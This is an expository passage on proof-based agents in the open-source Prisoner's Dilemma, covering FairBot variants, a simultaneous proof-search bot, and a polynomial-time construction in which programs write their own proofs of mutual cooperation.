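A bounded FairBot still defects when its search ends without a proof. The simultaneous search proposed by transhumanist_atom_understander removes this default, since the agent acts only on what it has proved. The first version, from November 2026, cooperated if, before finding a proof of its own cooperation, it found a proof that its opponent provably cooperates. It cooperated with CooperateBot and a copy of itself, but ran forever against DefectBot.

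In the December 3 version, transhumanist_atom_understander's bot has the same condition for cooperating, that PA proves the opponent's cooperation. Its new condition for defecting is that a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own defection. The bot cooperates with its copy, and it stops and defects against DefectBot. It does not exploit CooperateBot, so it corresponds to FairBot rather than PrudentBot. The author's decision program ran out of time on the match between two copies, but the AI model Claude found the missing lemma, and the result then followed by Löb's theorem. The bot shows that an agent can do without a default. However, because its conditions refer to the order of proofs, GL's fixed-point theorem no longer guarantees that the formulas of a match determine a unique result.

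Slepnev proposed getting rid of the search itself. cousin_it (2026), in *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time*, describes programs that write the proof they need instead of looking for it. For two identical programs, the task reduces to writing a program that returns a proof of the sentence P, "this program returns a valid proof of P". A straightforward attempt fails because the proof would have to describe every step of its own construction, including the steps that print it. The solution, whose key idea came from the AI model Sonnet, uses two subprograms:

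1. Helper returns a proof of H, the sentence "if Helper returns a valid proof of H, the whole program returns a valid proof of P".
2. VerifyHelper runs Helper, records each step, checks the result, and turns the record into a proof that Helper did return a valid proof of H.
3. The main program joins the two proofs with one application of modus ponens, which gives a proof of P.

The record from step 2 makes up most of the output. Helper does not have to repeat it, because a fixed, shorter argument shows that VerifyHelper works correctly on any input. So no proof has to contain itself, and the construction takes polynomial time. The programs can also prove that they finish within a certain polynomial time limit, so two agents that both face deadlines could use the method.

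Slepnev has not yet written the code. Direct construction also loses some of the robustness that made FairBot attractive, since a small change to one program can break the other's proof even if the changed program behaves as before. He suggests that agents could publish partial proofs about themselves for others to build on. He now thinks agents should first negotiate a joint strategy, a step he calls "necessarily a bit fuzzy", and then use proofs as a "handshake" to guarantee that everyone will follow it. On this view, it does not matter that the method looks for one particular proof, because the agents have already chosen what to prove.
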